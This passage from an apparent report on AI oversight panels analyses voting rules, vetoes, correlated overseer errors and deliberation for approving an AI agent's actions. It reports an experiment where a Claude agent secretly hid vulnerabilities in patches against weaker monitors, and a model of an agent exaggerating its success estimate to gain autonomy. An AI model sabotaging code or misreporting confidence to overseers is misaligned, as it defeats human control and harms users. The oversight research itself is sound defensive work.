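| Majority rule | 79.3% | 0.4% | 58.9 |
| One colleague and at least one other overseer | 77.0% | 3.1% | 57.4 |

The last row shows the same 2-1-1 rule with the double vote given to the wrong person, which does worse than a simple majority. The correct weights do much better than a majority but only slightly better than the veto rule, which doesn't require knowing who the expert is. A company with poor estimates of its overseers' accuracy should therefore keep equal votes and focus on choosing a suitable quota.

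The first two rows also show that the colleagues' 200 readings add only a tenth of a unit. If the company really knows that the engineer is this much better, it should probably assign the other two to other work.

### Stated confidence

An overseer may be certain about one request and guessing about the next, but a fixed weight counts both judgments equally. If she could state reliable probabilities, the panel could weight each judgment by the log-odds of her stated probability instead of by her average record. A judgment she is 90% sure of would then get a weight of 2.20, and one she is 99% sure of would get 4.60. But if she says 99% when she is right only 80% of the time, her judgment gets more than three times the weight it should.

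The programmers who missed hidden defects and the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers showed that this kind of overconfidence is a serious risk. Weighting their judgments by stated confidence would have amplified their errors.

People may also distort their answers on purpose. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an agent that reports its chance of success to someone who decides whether it may act alone. Suppose the agent loses *c*(*r* − *p*)² for reporting *r* when the true chance is *p*, and gains *gr* because a higher report makes approval more likely. Its best report is *p* + *g*/(2*c*), so it exaggerates even though it is penalized for inaccuracy. An overseer who wants a particular outcome has a similar incentive. The security officer, who is held responsible for breaches but not for delays, would understate how safe she thinks an action is.

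One remedy is to check the panel's combined confidence against past cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) does this with AI agents that debate a question. It pools their stated probabilities, uses cases with known answers to set a threshold for the pooled figure, and escalates any case that falls below it. This works even if the individual agents are poorly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. An organisation can't assume they will when the agent being overseen gets new tools or a new task.

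Another approach is to let overseers learn from feedback when to abstain. In Karge's *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), each voter counts her right and wrong answers and votes only if she is sure enough that her accuracy is above one half. After three right answers and two wrong ones, she would be about 65% sure, so she would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%. Karge proves a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for groups that filter themselves this way.

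The filter would not remove the composite overseers. They approve nearly everything and most requests are safe, so their approvals would usually be correct, and they would soon conclude from feedback that they should vote. Abstentions also need their own rule, because under an ordinary quota they count as refusals.

### Fields of expertise

It seems natural to give the engineer more weight on database commands and the security officer more weight on firewall changes. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) starts from the observation that expertise often influences group judgments, but that it is less clear how it should. One answer is the log-odds rule, which weights each person by their accuracy on that type of action. But with three overseers, five types of action and two error rates for each combination, this requires estimating thirty numbers, most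 of them from very few harmful cases.

Job titles, which organisations are therefore tempted to use, are weak evidence of how well someone oversees an agent, since many careful code reviewers still approve some of its actions without close review. Shapley and Grofman suggest that experts without track records could rate one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a similar scheme, in which judges score each expert by the log-odds of the competence they perceive. Ratings are easy to collect, but colleagues who have never seen the engineer face a harmful command can rate only his reputation.

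Expertise can also cover only part of a request. The engineer knows best what a deletion command will do, but the head of support knows that forty guests in a group booking may share one name. If the company gives the engineer enough weight to decide alone, it loses the information that would have kept those guests' reservations from being deleted.

### Refusals that approvals should not outweigh

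The log-odds rule treats a refusal as evidence, which enough contrary evidence can always outweigh unless the overseer never refuses a safe action. This is reasonable when the overseers are trying to work out whether 40,000 rows are duplicates, but wrong when the security officer refuses because a contract forbids the deletion, since no number of approvals changes the contract.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the exact condition under which a weighted sum can override a veto. The setting is a set of software checks on an agent's action, each of which gives a score from 0, for a veto, to 1. The action runs if the weighted total reaches a threshold τ. If *W* is the sum of the weights and *w*ₘᵢₙ the smallest of them, the sum can release a vetoed action exactly when

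τ ≤ *W* − *w*ₘᵢₙ.

The proof considers the case most favourable to the action, in which the check with the least weight vetoes and all the others give full marks. If even that total is below the threshold, every veto holds. An earlier draft claimed that any scoring rule in which higher scores always help would sometimes override a veto. A reviewer refuted this with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5, which two full scores cannot reach.

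In the booking company's 2-1-1 rule, *W* − *w*ₘᵢₙ and the threshold are both 3, so the panel can override either of the engineer's colleagues. It can't override the engineer, because the other two have only 2 votes between them. Raising the threshold above 3 would protect everyone from being overridden, but with yes-or-no votes that is the veto rule. An organisation gains nothing from unequal weights if it gives every overseer a final say.

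Besanson also tested 66 sets of weights at four thresholds, or 264 combinations, on three checks that cover authority, resources and evidence. Each check has five possible responses, which makes 125 patterns, and a rule that follows the strictest check holds back 98 of them. In the worst of the 264 combinations, the weighted score released 48 of those 98. This happens, for example, when one check has all the weight and the threshold is half the top score, so the other two checks have no influence.

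Besanson still recommends weighted scores for choosing among actions that have already passed every hard requirement. A panel can likewise separate hard requirements from matters of degree by using a ballot that offers both an objection and a veto. The company would weight each objection by the overseer's record and treat any veto as final. It should limit vetoes to stated grounds, such as law, contract or the lack of a backup, so that an overseer can't use one to give an ordinary doubt unlimited weight.

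### Turning concern into a penalty

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach, which they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. Their overseers are scoring functions, in practice small language models, and not people with the authority to refuse. Each one scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences,

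Δ = Σ |*q*ᵢ(action) − *q*ᵢ(alternative)|,

and the system picks the option with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where *U* is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness.

Since the formula ignores the direction of each difference, one overseer's enthusiasm can't cancel another's concern. It even adds to the penalty. What can outweigh concern is the agent's own estimate *U*, and the multiplier λ determines how easily. After each action, the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a safe one, and updates

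λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful result raises λ by as much as 19 safe results lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm then stays at or below α, whatever requests arrive, provided that the cautious alternative is always harmless and a large enough λ always selects it.

A test of the method used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches. Each instance saw four randomly chosen project files for context.

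| Setting | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The penalty method kept harm close to its targets, but at a target of 5% it recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points of usefulness that separate the cautious patch from no oversight. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold controlled harm about as well under steady conditions. When the share of sabotaged tasks jumped from 20% to 80%, the majority vote overshot its target substantially, while the penalty method stayed within about 2 points.

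A company could ask human overseers for scores instead of votes, but the experiments give no evidence of how people would use the scale. The method also adjusts only after it detects harm, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Occasional failures may be an acceptable way to learn the right level of caution for routine code changes, but a company needs to prevent even the first deletion of a live database that has no backup.

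## When overseers make the same mistakes

Suppose the agent's request describes the 40,000 rows as "confirmed duplicates", and the engineer, the security officer and the head of customer support all believe it. Their three judgments are then effectively one opinion. The quota formula and the log-odds weights both assume that one overseer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. When it does, the overseers' errors are dependent, and a panel usually helps less than the formulas predict.

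An organisation has to measure dependence separately for harmful and safe actions. Across a mixture of the two, even independent overseers would tend to agree, simply because competent people approve the safe actions and refuse the harmful ones. Suppose two overseers each approve 40% of harmful actions. If they err independently, both approve 16% of them. If both in fact approve 28%, their errors have a correlation of

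*r* = (0.28 − 0.16)/(0.40 − 0.16) = 0.5.

The numerator is how much more often the two overseers err together than they would by chance, and the denominator is what that excess would be if they always erred together. A correlation of 0 therefore means there is no excess, and 1 means they miss exactly the same actions.

### Why errors coincide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several causes that can affect many votes at once: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. For overseers, the most obvious shared evidence is the agent's summary. Two engineers may also have learned from the same manual that records with the same name and date are always duplicates, use the same tool that shows only the first hundred rows, or ask the same AI assistant. Some cases mislead nearly everyone. For example, a group booking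 looks like a set of duplicates to anybody who has not heard about the group.

Copying differs from a common cause because one overseer's vote directly influences another's. Separate, secret votes prevent copying but don't remove common causes. The Encyclopedia calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because they don't affect one another. Three overseers who have never met will still make the same error if they trust the same false summary.

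Fatigue seems to harm a panel mainly by lowering everyone's catch rate, and only slightly by making overseers miss the same actions. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after fifty prompts. If three overseers with these catch rates were all fresh half the time and all tired the other half, the veto rule would catch 28.5% of harmful actions, compared with 29.5% for three independent overseers with the same average catch rate.

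### A common-cause model

A simple model describes dependence with one number, *c*. With probability *c*, something makes all the overseers act as one, and their shared answer is as reliable as a single overseer's. Otherwise they judge independently. The panel's catch rate is then

*c* × (catch rate of one overseer) + (1 − *c*) × (catch rate of an independent panel).

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two overseers' errors. Composite overseers each approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of harmful ones. Under the veto rule, three of them would catch 35.5% of harmful actions if their errors were independent. At *c* = 0.5, they would catch 0.5 × 13.6% + 0.5 × 35.5%, or 24.6%.

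| Rule for three composite overseers | Harmful actions caught, *c* = 0 | Harmful actions caught, *c* = 0.5 | Safe actions blocked, *c* = 0 | Safe actions blocked, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 0.3% | 6.9% | under 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Majority rule | 5.0% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Veto rule | 35.5% | 24.6% | 8.7% | 5.9% |

Dependence moves every rule towards the performance of one overseer, who catches 13.6% and blocks 3.0%. The veto rule gets worse at catching harm, while majority rule gets better because, without dependence, a majority of these overseers was worse at it than one alone. At *c* = 1 the rules are identical. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* includes an example of this kind, in which the chance of the right result is the same for any number of voters under majority rule or any other simple voting rule.

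Dependence also limits the share of harmful actions that extra vetoes can catch. However many composite overseers the company adds, that share is at most 1 − 0.864*c*, or 57% at *c* = 0.5. If *c* is above about 0.13, adding vetoes can never match the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's automated check.

Engineers who design safety systems call this problem common-cause failure. A plant may shut down when any one of three sensors reports danger, as under the veto rule, or only when two do, as under majority rule. Suppose each sensor misses one danger in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, all three miss a danger once in a billion times. But a flood or a calibration mistake can disable all three. Engineers often model this by assuming that a fixed share of each sensor's failures affects every sensor at once. If that share is 5%, all three miss about one danger in 20,000.

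Dependence between overseers increases harmful approvals most, in relative terms, when each overseer is reliable. Three composite overseers with vetoes let through 64% of harmful actions if they are independent and 75% at *c* = 0.5, an increase of less than a fifth. Three excellent overseers who each approve only 5% of harmful actions would together approve about one in 8,000 if independent, but one in 380 at *c* = 0.05, which is about 21 times as many. An organisation that has trained its overseers well therefore has more reason to worry about shared causes of their mistakes than one whose overseers click through prompts.

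### How many independent overseers a panel is worth

Statisticians often convert correlation into an effective number of independent judgments. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, gives the variance of the average of *n* equally correlated errors as σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. For independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three overseers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones by this measure. As the panel grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/*r*, so no panel with that correlation is worth more than two independent overseers.

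*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the measure to nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They also shared a bias toward answering "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the errors on those 51 items but was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Human overseers may be less alike than these models, but they could inherit this kind of bias if each consults a language model.

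The effective number measures how precise an average is, so it doesn't exactly measure how well a voting rule performs. The three composite overseers at *c* = 0.5 have an *n*ₑ of 1.5, but when each has a veto, they catch as much as 1.9 independent overseers would.

Krishna Ladha proved a guarantee for majorities in 1992 that needs only the voters' average accuracy and their pairwise correlations. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give it, the majority is right with probability at least *d*²/(σ² + *d*²). Here *d* is the expected number of correct votes beyond half, and σ² is now the variance of that number. If all voters have the same accuracy *p* and the same correlation, this simplifies to

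(*p* − ½)² / ((*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₑ).

With *p* = 0.7, the formula guarantees that a majority is more accurate than one person only if the panel is equivalent to more than about twelve independent overseers. Even on a very large panel, that requires a correlation below 0.08.

Fortunately, the guarantee is very conservative, as Arrhenius and Markström point out. In the common-cause model, a majority vote among three or more people is more accurate than one person's judgment at any *c* below 1, provided each person is right more than half the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) describes a similar but more general later result by Ladha. When voters judge independently once some shared influence is fixed, the majority keeps an advantage under broad conditions, though the advantage shrinks as correlation rises.

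The guarantee has to be conservative because pairwise correlations don't determine how errors cluster. Braha and de Aguiar credit Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that the same individual accuracies and correlations can produce majority votes with very different accuracy. Suppose three overseers each catch 70% of harmful actions. In every row below except the first, any two overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.2.

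| How the misses fall | Majority rule catches | Veto rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| Common cause with *c* = 0.2 | 76.7% | 91.8% |
| All three miss together, or at most one misses | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Two often miss together, but never all three | 60.4% | 100% |

Majority rule does best when the overseers' misses fall on the same few actions, because an action that fools all three uses three errors when two would have been enough to get it approved. The veto rule does best when no bad action gets past all three. An organisation that knows only how correlated the misses are therefore can't tell which rule the correlation will hurt, and under the last pattern a majority is less reliable than one of its members.

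Errors can also be negatively correlated, which happens when overseers watch for different things. Suppose the engineer catches only faulty commands, the security officer only improper permissions and the head of support only threats to guests. Each catches every case of their own kind, and each kind makes up a third of the harmful actions. If each has a veto, together they catch everything, while three overseers with the same catch rates whose errors were independent would catch 70%. Under majority rule they would catch nothing, because two colleagues would outvote the only person who saw the problem. Specialists therefore need vetoes, at least within their own fields.

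### The ceiling on adding overseers

Under Condorcet's theorem, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right, but this usually fails when votes are not independent. Braha and de Aguiar recount several versions of this result. Philip Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy regardless of its size, and Sven Berg showed in 1993 that strong positive correlation can do the same. Marcus Pivato showed in 2017, however, that large groups still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the group grows, which can happen when people influence only those near them.

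The Encyclopedia entry, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains why the majority's accuracy has a ceiling. Overseers' errors may be independent once we account for everything they share, such as the summary, the tools and the training, but in some cases those shared factors will mislead most people. As a panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the chance that the shared factors favor the right answer, plus half the chance that they favor neither answer.

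For example, overseers who are right 70% of the time might be right about 85% of ordinary requests but only 10% of misleading ones, with one request in five misleading. A majority vote of three overseers is then right 76% of the time, and adding more overseers raises this to at most about 80%. If all these requests are harmful, the veto rule can exceed that limit because it needs only one person to see through the deception. Three overseers with vetoes would catch 85% of the requests, and sixteen would catch 96%, though that many vetoes would also block more safe actions. The veto rule still fails when nobody on the panel could see the danger, such as when the only sign of a problem is in a table that no overseer can open.

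### Sharing an AI assistant

An AI assistant that advises every overseer acts as Boland's influential source, which the literature calls an opinion leader. In that model, each voter follows the leader with some probability *h* and otherwise relies on her own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, expresses this influence as covariances and correlations. In the simplest case, where the leader and the voters are equally accurate, two voters' errors have a correlation of *h*².

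Advice from a shared assistant can make a panel less accurate even when it makes each overseer more accurate. Suppose each overseer is right 70% of the time without help, the assistant is right 75% of the time, and each overseer follows its advice on half of the requests.

| Accuracy | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 77.5% |
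| Majority of nine | 90.1% | 78.9% |
| Majority of a very large panel | nearly 100% | 75.0% |

When the assistant is wrong, each overseer is right only 35% of the time, so the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong too. If overseers followed the assistant less than about 29% of the time, the majority would usually be right despite the assistant's error.

A company can avoid this problem and still use the assistant's information by giving the assistant its own vote. If the three overseers judge without seeing its advice, the log-odds weights imply following the assistant unless all three disagree with it. The panel is then right nearly 82% of the time, more often than with shared advice or no advice. This assumes that the assistant doesn't rely on the same false summary as the overseers, and the rule suits decisions where both kinds of error are about equally bad.

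The assumption that overseers follow the assistant half the time is invented, but heavy reliance is realistic. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers ended up about as accurate as the model alone, though that doesn't show how often they made the same mistakes as each other. Measuring that requires comparing several people's answers to the same questions, with and without the advice.

### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

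A panel that agrees because of a common cause looks the same as one that agrees because each member checked the action. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes this point about people who consult several AI systems. It cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent.

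In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan extends the argument with a rule of the Sanhedrin, which tried capital cases under Talmudic law. If every judge voted to convict, the court acquitted. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against capture, where a ruler or powerful litigant forces the judges to convict regardless of guilt. A captured court convicts unanimously, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were free.

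The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose five overseers are each right 70% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that all five approve regardless of the action, perhaps because a manager has told them to. Dewan's formula then gives these likelihood ratios for five and four approvals:

*L*(5) = (0.9 × 0.7⁵ + 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 2.5

*L*(4) = (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

The manager's order never produces a refusal, so the second line has no term for it. Without the order, five approvals would have a ratio of 69. With the order, five approvals are hardly better evidence than three approvals and two refusals, which have a ratio of 2.3. If safe and harmful actions are equally common, the probability that the action is safe is 93% after four approvals but only 71% after five.

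This is awkward for the veto rule, which releases an action only after the one result that the common cause can produce. But the reversal depends on several conditions:

- **The common cause has to be likely enough.** For these five overseers, it takes a probability of only about 1.2%. For three overseers with the same accuracy, it takes 17%.
- **It has to be largely unrelated to the truth.** Dewan notes that when judges copy the first few honest votes, their agreement still carries information, so the reversal is less clean. In the example, if all five instead shared one overseer's honest judgment 10% of the time, five approvals would have a ratio of 6.9. That is still below 12.7, but on a panel of three there would be no reversal at all.
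- **It has to produce unanimity.** If one in ten of the manager's orders left a token refusal, the ratio for four approvals would fall to 9.4. Dewan accepts that some captured courts tolerate dissent, and gives Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015 as an example, where control of a majority was enough.
- **A lone refusal has to be weak evidence of danger.** This fails for the composite overseers, who refuse so rarely that two approvals and a refusal have a ratio of 0.28. Unanimous approval remains the best sign of safety on any panel of fewer than fifteen of them.

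Unanimity deserves less confidence than the formula that assumes independence suggests, and this broader lesson depends on fewer conditions. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. They estimate that some analyses of a test used in cryptography, by ignoring such failures, understate its error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

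It makes sense to treat unanimous approval of a high-stakes action as a reason to check what the overseers had in common. A company should not copy the Sanhedrin by blocking every unanimous approval, because an overseer who wants the action to run would then have a reason to refuse it. Dewan proves that the last judge to vote under such a rule would do this. Dewan also argues that a court discourages false dissent by recording each judge's reasons. Written reasons would help a company too, because they can show whether three approvals came from three separate checks or from one sentence in the agent's summary.

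### Copying and shared causes can leave the same record

Wang simulated a panel in which one AI agent proposes an answer and three others review it before all four vote. Each agent's private judgment is right 90% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that all of them share a single judgment, as in the common-cause model. Wang then varied the probability that a reviewer copies the proposal instead of using its own judgment.

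| Result | No copying | 80% copying |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All reviewers approve, if the proposal is wrong | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| The majority decision is wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |

At 80% copying, four agents are barely better than one, though their agreement looks much more impressive. If the reviewers judge before they see the proposal, the error rate stays at 3.5%. The reviewers are simulated agents that follow a fixed copying rule, so the results show how copying affects a panel but not how often human overseers copy.

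Copying also weakens escalation, because many organisations send only disputed cases to another person. Based on Wang's figures, a unanimously approved proposal is wrong 1.5% of the time without copying and 6.5% with it, and none of these errors would reach the next reviewer. Escalating a random sample of unanimous cases would expose some of these errors, but it would improve decisions only if the next reviewer erred less often than the panel on those cases.

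An organisation may not be able to tell from past votes whether a panel's members share false beliefs or copy each other. Wang shows that, with one proposer and one equally accurate reviewer, an 80% chance of a shared judgment produces exactly the same pattern of votes and correct answers as an 80% chance of copying. In both cases, two agents who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 3.6% of cases, compared with 18% if they judged independently. The two problems need different remedies, since hiding the proposer's answer eliminates copying but does nothing about a shared false belief. To find the cause, an organisation can record each reviewer's judgment before and after she sees the other's, or randomly vary whether she sees it at all.

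### Measuring and reducing dependence

The most direct way to measure shared mistakes is to give all the overseers the same planted test requests, record their votes separately, and apply each voting rule to the results. This shows what majority rule and the veto rule would have caught. It requires no assumption about how errors cluster, but it needs many tests. With 60 harmful ones, an estimate of a small correlation between overseers' errors has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.25.

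Sasahara and colleagues suggest measuring how often a panel splits. In their terms, a panel has a "dissent deficit" if it splits less often than independent voters would, after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy. Three independent composite overseers would split on 35% of harmful tests. If the company's panel splits on only 18%, *c* is about 0.5 under the common-cause model. A low split rate is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether all three overseers tend to miss the same actions, so the company should also count the harmful tests that all three approved.

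In Wang's simulation, continually collecting private judgments led to fewer errors than using a fixed panel whose members reviewed separately, but the cost exceeded the benefit in five of six settings. For most companies, an occasional test, repeated when the agent or its tools change, is probably more sensible.

To reduce dependence between the overseers, the company should change whatever they share. For the deletion, the engineer could query the database himself without reading the agent's summary, while the head of support checks a sample of bookings with the hotels. Having the overseers use different assistants is less reliable because, as Wang notes, separate models can still share training data and tools.

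Choosing people who make different mistakes can matter more than choosing the most accurate ones. In one of Wang's comparisons, the simulated humans erred twice as often as the AI agents. When the agents' errors were independent, the best panel within the budget consisted entirely of agents. When the agents always erred together, the best arrangement had a human propose the answer, one agent review it and a second human settle any disagreement. Similarly, if two overseers with vetoes each catch 60% of harmful actions but always miss the same ones, replacing one of them with somebody who catches only 20% but errs independently raises the panel's catch rate from 60% to 68%.

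## Reviewing apart, in turn or together

The three overseers of the deletion could each judge it before hearing from the others, vote in turn, seeing the earlier votes, or discuss it before voting. An organisation can combine any of these procedures with any voting rule. The choice of procedure affects how much of the overseers' knowledge the vote reflects and how easily one person's mistake spreads to the others.

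### Letting overseers see each other's votes

The mildest form of contact is to show people how the others voted and let them vote again. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, tested this in 60 trials with 20 people each. Participants answered a factual question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. They then saw the others' answers and gave a final one. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points where most people had first been right, and fell by 6.3 points where most had been wrong. In one trial, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%.

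People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% compared with 13%), so the changes gave some information about which answer was correct. But people in the majority rarely have a reason to switch, so most changes make the majority larger.

When the minority joins the majority, the decision under majority rule stays the same, but the panel looks more certain than it was. Under the veto rule, the switch can allow an action that a secret vote would have blocked. Suppose three overseers each approve 94.1% of safe actions and 40.4% of harmful ones, like Yan's participants, and judge independently at first. The table shows what happens if an overseer who sees that she alone refused sometimes switches to approval.

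| How often a lone refuser gives way | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Half the time | 21.2% | 8.8% |
| Always | 35.8% | 1.0% |

The last row is identical to majority rule. A company that gives everyone a veto but shows the votes as they come in may therefore end up with something close to a majority vote.

### Voting in turn

If overseers vote one after another, the early votes can outweigh a later overseer's own impression. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose each overseer is right 70% of the time, safe and harmful actions are equally common, and both errors are equally bad. The engineer votes first and follows his own impression. The security officer votes second, and if her impression contradicts his vote, the two cancel out and she follows her own. If both approve, their two favourable judgments outweigh any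 doubt the head of support has, so she approves whatever her own impression is. The next person therefore learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after that.

| Accuracy of a majority | Secret votes | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three overseers | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Nine overseers | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| A very large panel | nearly 100% | 84.5% |

With three overseers, voting in turn instead of in secret doesn't change the result of a majority vote, because the third vote matters only if the first two differ. Under the veto rule, overseers who vote in turn all approve a harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 2.7% if they vote honestly in secret, and they block 51% of safe actions instead of 65.7%.

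The head of support is reasoning like a strategic voter, except that she can see her colleagues' approvals instead of imagining them. For high-stakes requests, her reasoning is just as unreliable as the voter's if those colleagues approve nearly everything, as the composite overseers do.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* compared the two procedures in a laboratory, where groups answered two-choice questions that most people got right on their own. When participants voted in turn and could see how many earlier voters had chosen each answer, 160 of 200 majorities were correct, compared with 179 when they could not see this. Yet individual participants were right more often when they could see the earlier votes. An organisation that measures only its overseers' individual accuracy could therefore conclude that showing earlier votes helps, even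 when it makes the panels' majority decisions less accurate.

Visible votes may, however, help on questions that most people get wrong. Frey and van de Rijt report in *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* that visible votes raised the share of correct majorities on such questions from 9% to 30% in groups of 100. In the laboratory the share rose from 35% to 57.5%, though that difference could be chance. Online groups of 15 showed no improvement. They suggest that a few early correct votes may draw later voters' attention to whatever reveals the answer.

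This exception matters for overseers who miss most of the dangerous commands. A refusal from one of them may make the next person read the command properly, whereas an approval mostly encourages her to click "approve" too. A company that uses majority rule could try showing overseers their colleagues' refusals, with reasons, while hiding approvals. For this to work, overseers must not be able to tell whether their colleagues have voted yet, or they will read silence as approval.

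### Reputation and seniority

Overseers who vote in turn may also hide their doubts to protect their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, model experts who speak in sequence and care only about appearing well informed. If everyone already expects the answer to be yes, an expert whose evidence points to no will say yes anyway, because she thinks her evidence is probably mistaken and that reporting it would make her look incompetent. While experts still report honestly, each one who agrees with the earlier speakers strengthens the shared expectation, until the next speaker has the same reason to go along with it.

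Requests from an AI agent start out in this state, because nearly all of them are safe. If one in a hundred is harmful, and an overseer who is right 70% of the time suspects a request is harmful, the chance that it is harmful is still only 2.3%. If her manager rates her by how often she turns out to be right, she has a reason to approve it even when she votes first. Secret voting would not remove that incentive. The company would have to judge her on planted requests, or give more credit for a correct refusal than for a correct approval.

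A traditional remedy for deference is to let junior members speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the Talmud, in which the Sanhedrin begins with the lesser judges in capital cases. US Supreme Court justices used to vote in ascending order of seniority, partly to spare newer members pressure from senior colleagues. More recently, they have given their views in descending order, making their votes clear as they speak.

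In the model, the juniors-first rule is justified only under special conditions. If the most expert member speaks early, the others dare not disagree. But if several juniors have already agreed, the expert may stay silent, and the panel loses its best information. With five or more experts of nearly equal reputation, no speaking order brings out everything they know. Adding better experts can even make the herding worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen concede that collecting all the opinions at once sometimes works better than having members speak in any order. For a panel that votes through software, collecting them at once is also easier than working out who should go first.

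### Facts that only one overseer knows

Secret votes keep each overseer's judgment independent, but they don't combine the facts behind those judgments. Suppose all three overseers know two reasons to think the rows are duplicates: the names and dates match, and guests have complained about double invoices. Each also knows one reason for doubt that the others don't. The engineer has noticed separate payment references, the security officer knows that a different program wrote the rows, and the head of support has heard about a group booking. Each has two reasons to approve and one to refuse, so all three approve, even though together they have two reasons to approve and three to refuse.

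Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with the same structure, in which three people would each find a suspect guilty but would acquit if they pooled all their evidence. No voting rule, not even the veto rule, can correct the mistake, because no overseer refuses the action. The overseers have to exchange facts, which is the best argument for letting them talk.

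People who discuss a decision often fail to share the facts that matter. The first well-known experiment on this, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member read everything about the candidates, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

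In another 38 groups, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. The members still had every fact between them, and they were warned in the instructions that the others might know things they did not. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who favoured him. In the version designed to make candidate B look best, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards.

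Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how many people know each fact. If each of the three overseers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Both effects make it less likely that anyone will mention the one fact that would have stopped the deletion.

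Later research repeatedly found the same problem. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. Researchers deliberately design these experiments so that the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice. The results therefore show how badly discussion can fail, but not how often real panels face such a case.

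Some changes to the discussion help. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports that students discussing a murder mystery did better if they believed the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit. Telling overseers that the question "are these rows duplicates?" has a findable answer may have a similar effect. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

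The evidence that disagreement helps is less clear. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) argues that dissent before discussion improves the decision, but Stasser and Titus found no benefit when the members were split between the two weaker candidates. An approval panel could more simply have each overseer write down what she has found that is not in the agent's request, and read these notes before anyone gives an opinion.

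### Agreement without better evidence

Discussion can also lead people to agree for reasons unrelated to the facts. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several other people, who secretly worked for Asch, give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made the mistake. When one other person gave the right answer, participants conformed about a quarter as often. An overseer who disagrees with both colleagues on a panel of three has no such ally.

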